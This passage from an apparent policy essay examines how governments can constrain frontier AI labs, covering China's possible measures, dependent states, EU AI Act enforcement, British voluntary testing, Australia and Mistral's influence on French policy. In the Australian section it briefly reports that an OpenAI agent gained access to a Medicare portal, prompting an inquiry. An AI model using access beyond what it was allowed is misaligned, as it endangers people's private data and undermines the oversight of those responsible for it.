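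The easing suggests that Beijing cares about how its control affects private investment, as the Cairo Review argues. But the easing did not make Alibaba freer to defy the government. Ma returned to favor after years of near silence, and the 2026 travel rules cover Alibaba's engineers.

### When Beijing might go further

The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which China might take harder measures against its labs:

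- One lab becomes indispensable but resists guidance from the state.
- A model contributes to a serious cyberattack, a biological threat or unrest that officials cannot contain.
- A war or an acute crisis begins, most likely over Taiwan.
- An American lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities.
- Labs use foreign data centers or foreign capital in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable.

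The essay predicts that even then, officials would start with stricter licensing, compulsory access to models and control over computing power. It describes a formal takeover as likely only if a company were both central and unmanageable.

Manus met the last condition in a small way, and the Chinese government reacted as the essay predicts, by blocking a deal and restricting travel. The fourth condition is more worrying because Chinese leaders cannot easily tell when it has been met. Claude Mythos Preview could already have looked like such a threshold. The first condition seems least likely after the crackdown on Ant, since few Chinese founders would resist openly.

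### Governments that depend on foreign labs

Most countries have no frontier lab. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The two producer states control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the cost of keeping up with the best models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A dependent government can regulate what a lab does in its market, but if it demands too much, the lab can leave. Since June 2026, it has also had to worry that the US government will cut off its access.

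Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run some models on their own computers, keep open-weight models as a backup and share resources with neighbors. They think only a few states could train a frontier model. Guarantees would help only if the US government honored them in an emergency, when it would be most tempted to break them.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers of any dependent government. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is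 higher. No US agency has comparable general authority over frontier models.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened three weeks before those enforcement powers began, and its only known result under the EU rules was OpenAI's notice to officials. The case is weak evidence about how the Commission will use its larger powers, which were only four months old in December.

In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI law, but he withdrew the remark within days. Leaving a market of about 450 million people would be expensive, and most large developers later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta refused. A threat by the Commission to withdraw a model from the market is probably less credible than a threat to fine its developer, because withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model.

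The British government knows a lot about frontier models but has little legal authority over them. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the labs' consent. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by December 2026. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI, and the same month it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A British law that the US government disliked could put trade talks and data center investment at risk, so ministers have reason to prefer voluntary testing.

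The British prime minister has called for a global pact on AI instead. The call carries little political risk, because a pact would impose nothing on any lab until Washington and Beijing agreed, and Trump has rejected global regulation. Britain could still contribute to an agreement, because its testers have examined both American and Chinese models, and two governments that distrust each other would need inspectors with that kind of experience.

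The Australian government opened an inquiry after an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Australia's Privacy Act applies to foreign companies that do business there. The privacy commissioner can require such a company to answer questions and hand over documents, and the courts can impose penalties of A$50 million or more for serious breaches. OpenAI has good reasons to cooperate because it has Australian customers and a preliminary agreement to use a planned A$7 billion data center in Sydney.

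Those powers cover harm to Australians' data better than they cover the cause of the incident. To learn why the agent acted as it did, investigators need access to OpenAI's internal logs, its engineers and perhaps the model itself, all of which are in the United States. The US House of Representatives received only some of the logs it requested after the Hugging Face break-in, and Australia has less leverage than Congress. Australia could stop buying OpenAI's products or restrict the company's business in the country, but it could not supervise the next training run.

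Even a temporary ban can win changes from an AI company. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The company restored service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. These changes were cheap. Delaying a frontier model would cost OpenAI much more, and access to one national market might not be worth it.

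### Does a national champion make a government lenient?

France has Mistral, the most prominent European developer of general-purpose models. The company was months old in 2023, when the EU was negotiating the AI Act. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for these models, initially without penalties, instead of binding rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, campaigned against strict rules. President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced.

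Mistral got part of what it wanted. The final law kept binding duties but applied the heaviest ones only to models above the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, and it exempted most open-weight models from some paperwork. Two months after negotiators agreed on the law, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. The partnership angered members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies.

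France's position changed while Mistral was growing, which suggests that having a national champion makes a government more lenient. Germany, which had a smaller developer called Aleph Alpha, fits this pattern. But Italy signed the proposal without having a comparable company, and Britain has passed no law on frontier models even though its main lab, DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet. Governments without a champion may also avoid strict rules because they want foreign investment or fear American retaliation. Mistral probably affected how hard France argued more than which side it took.

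Having a national champion seems to make governments stricter about foreign ownership. French law lets ministers block foreign purchases of companies that work on critical technologies, including AI. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models. Selling Mistral to an American buyer would therefore face much more resistance from the French government than a risky new model would. China treated Manus similarly, and the Trump administration tried to keep Huang at Nvidia while letting the company sell more chips abroad.
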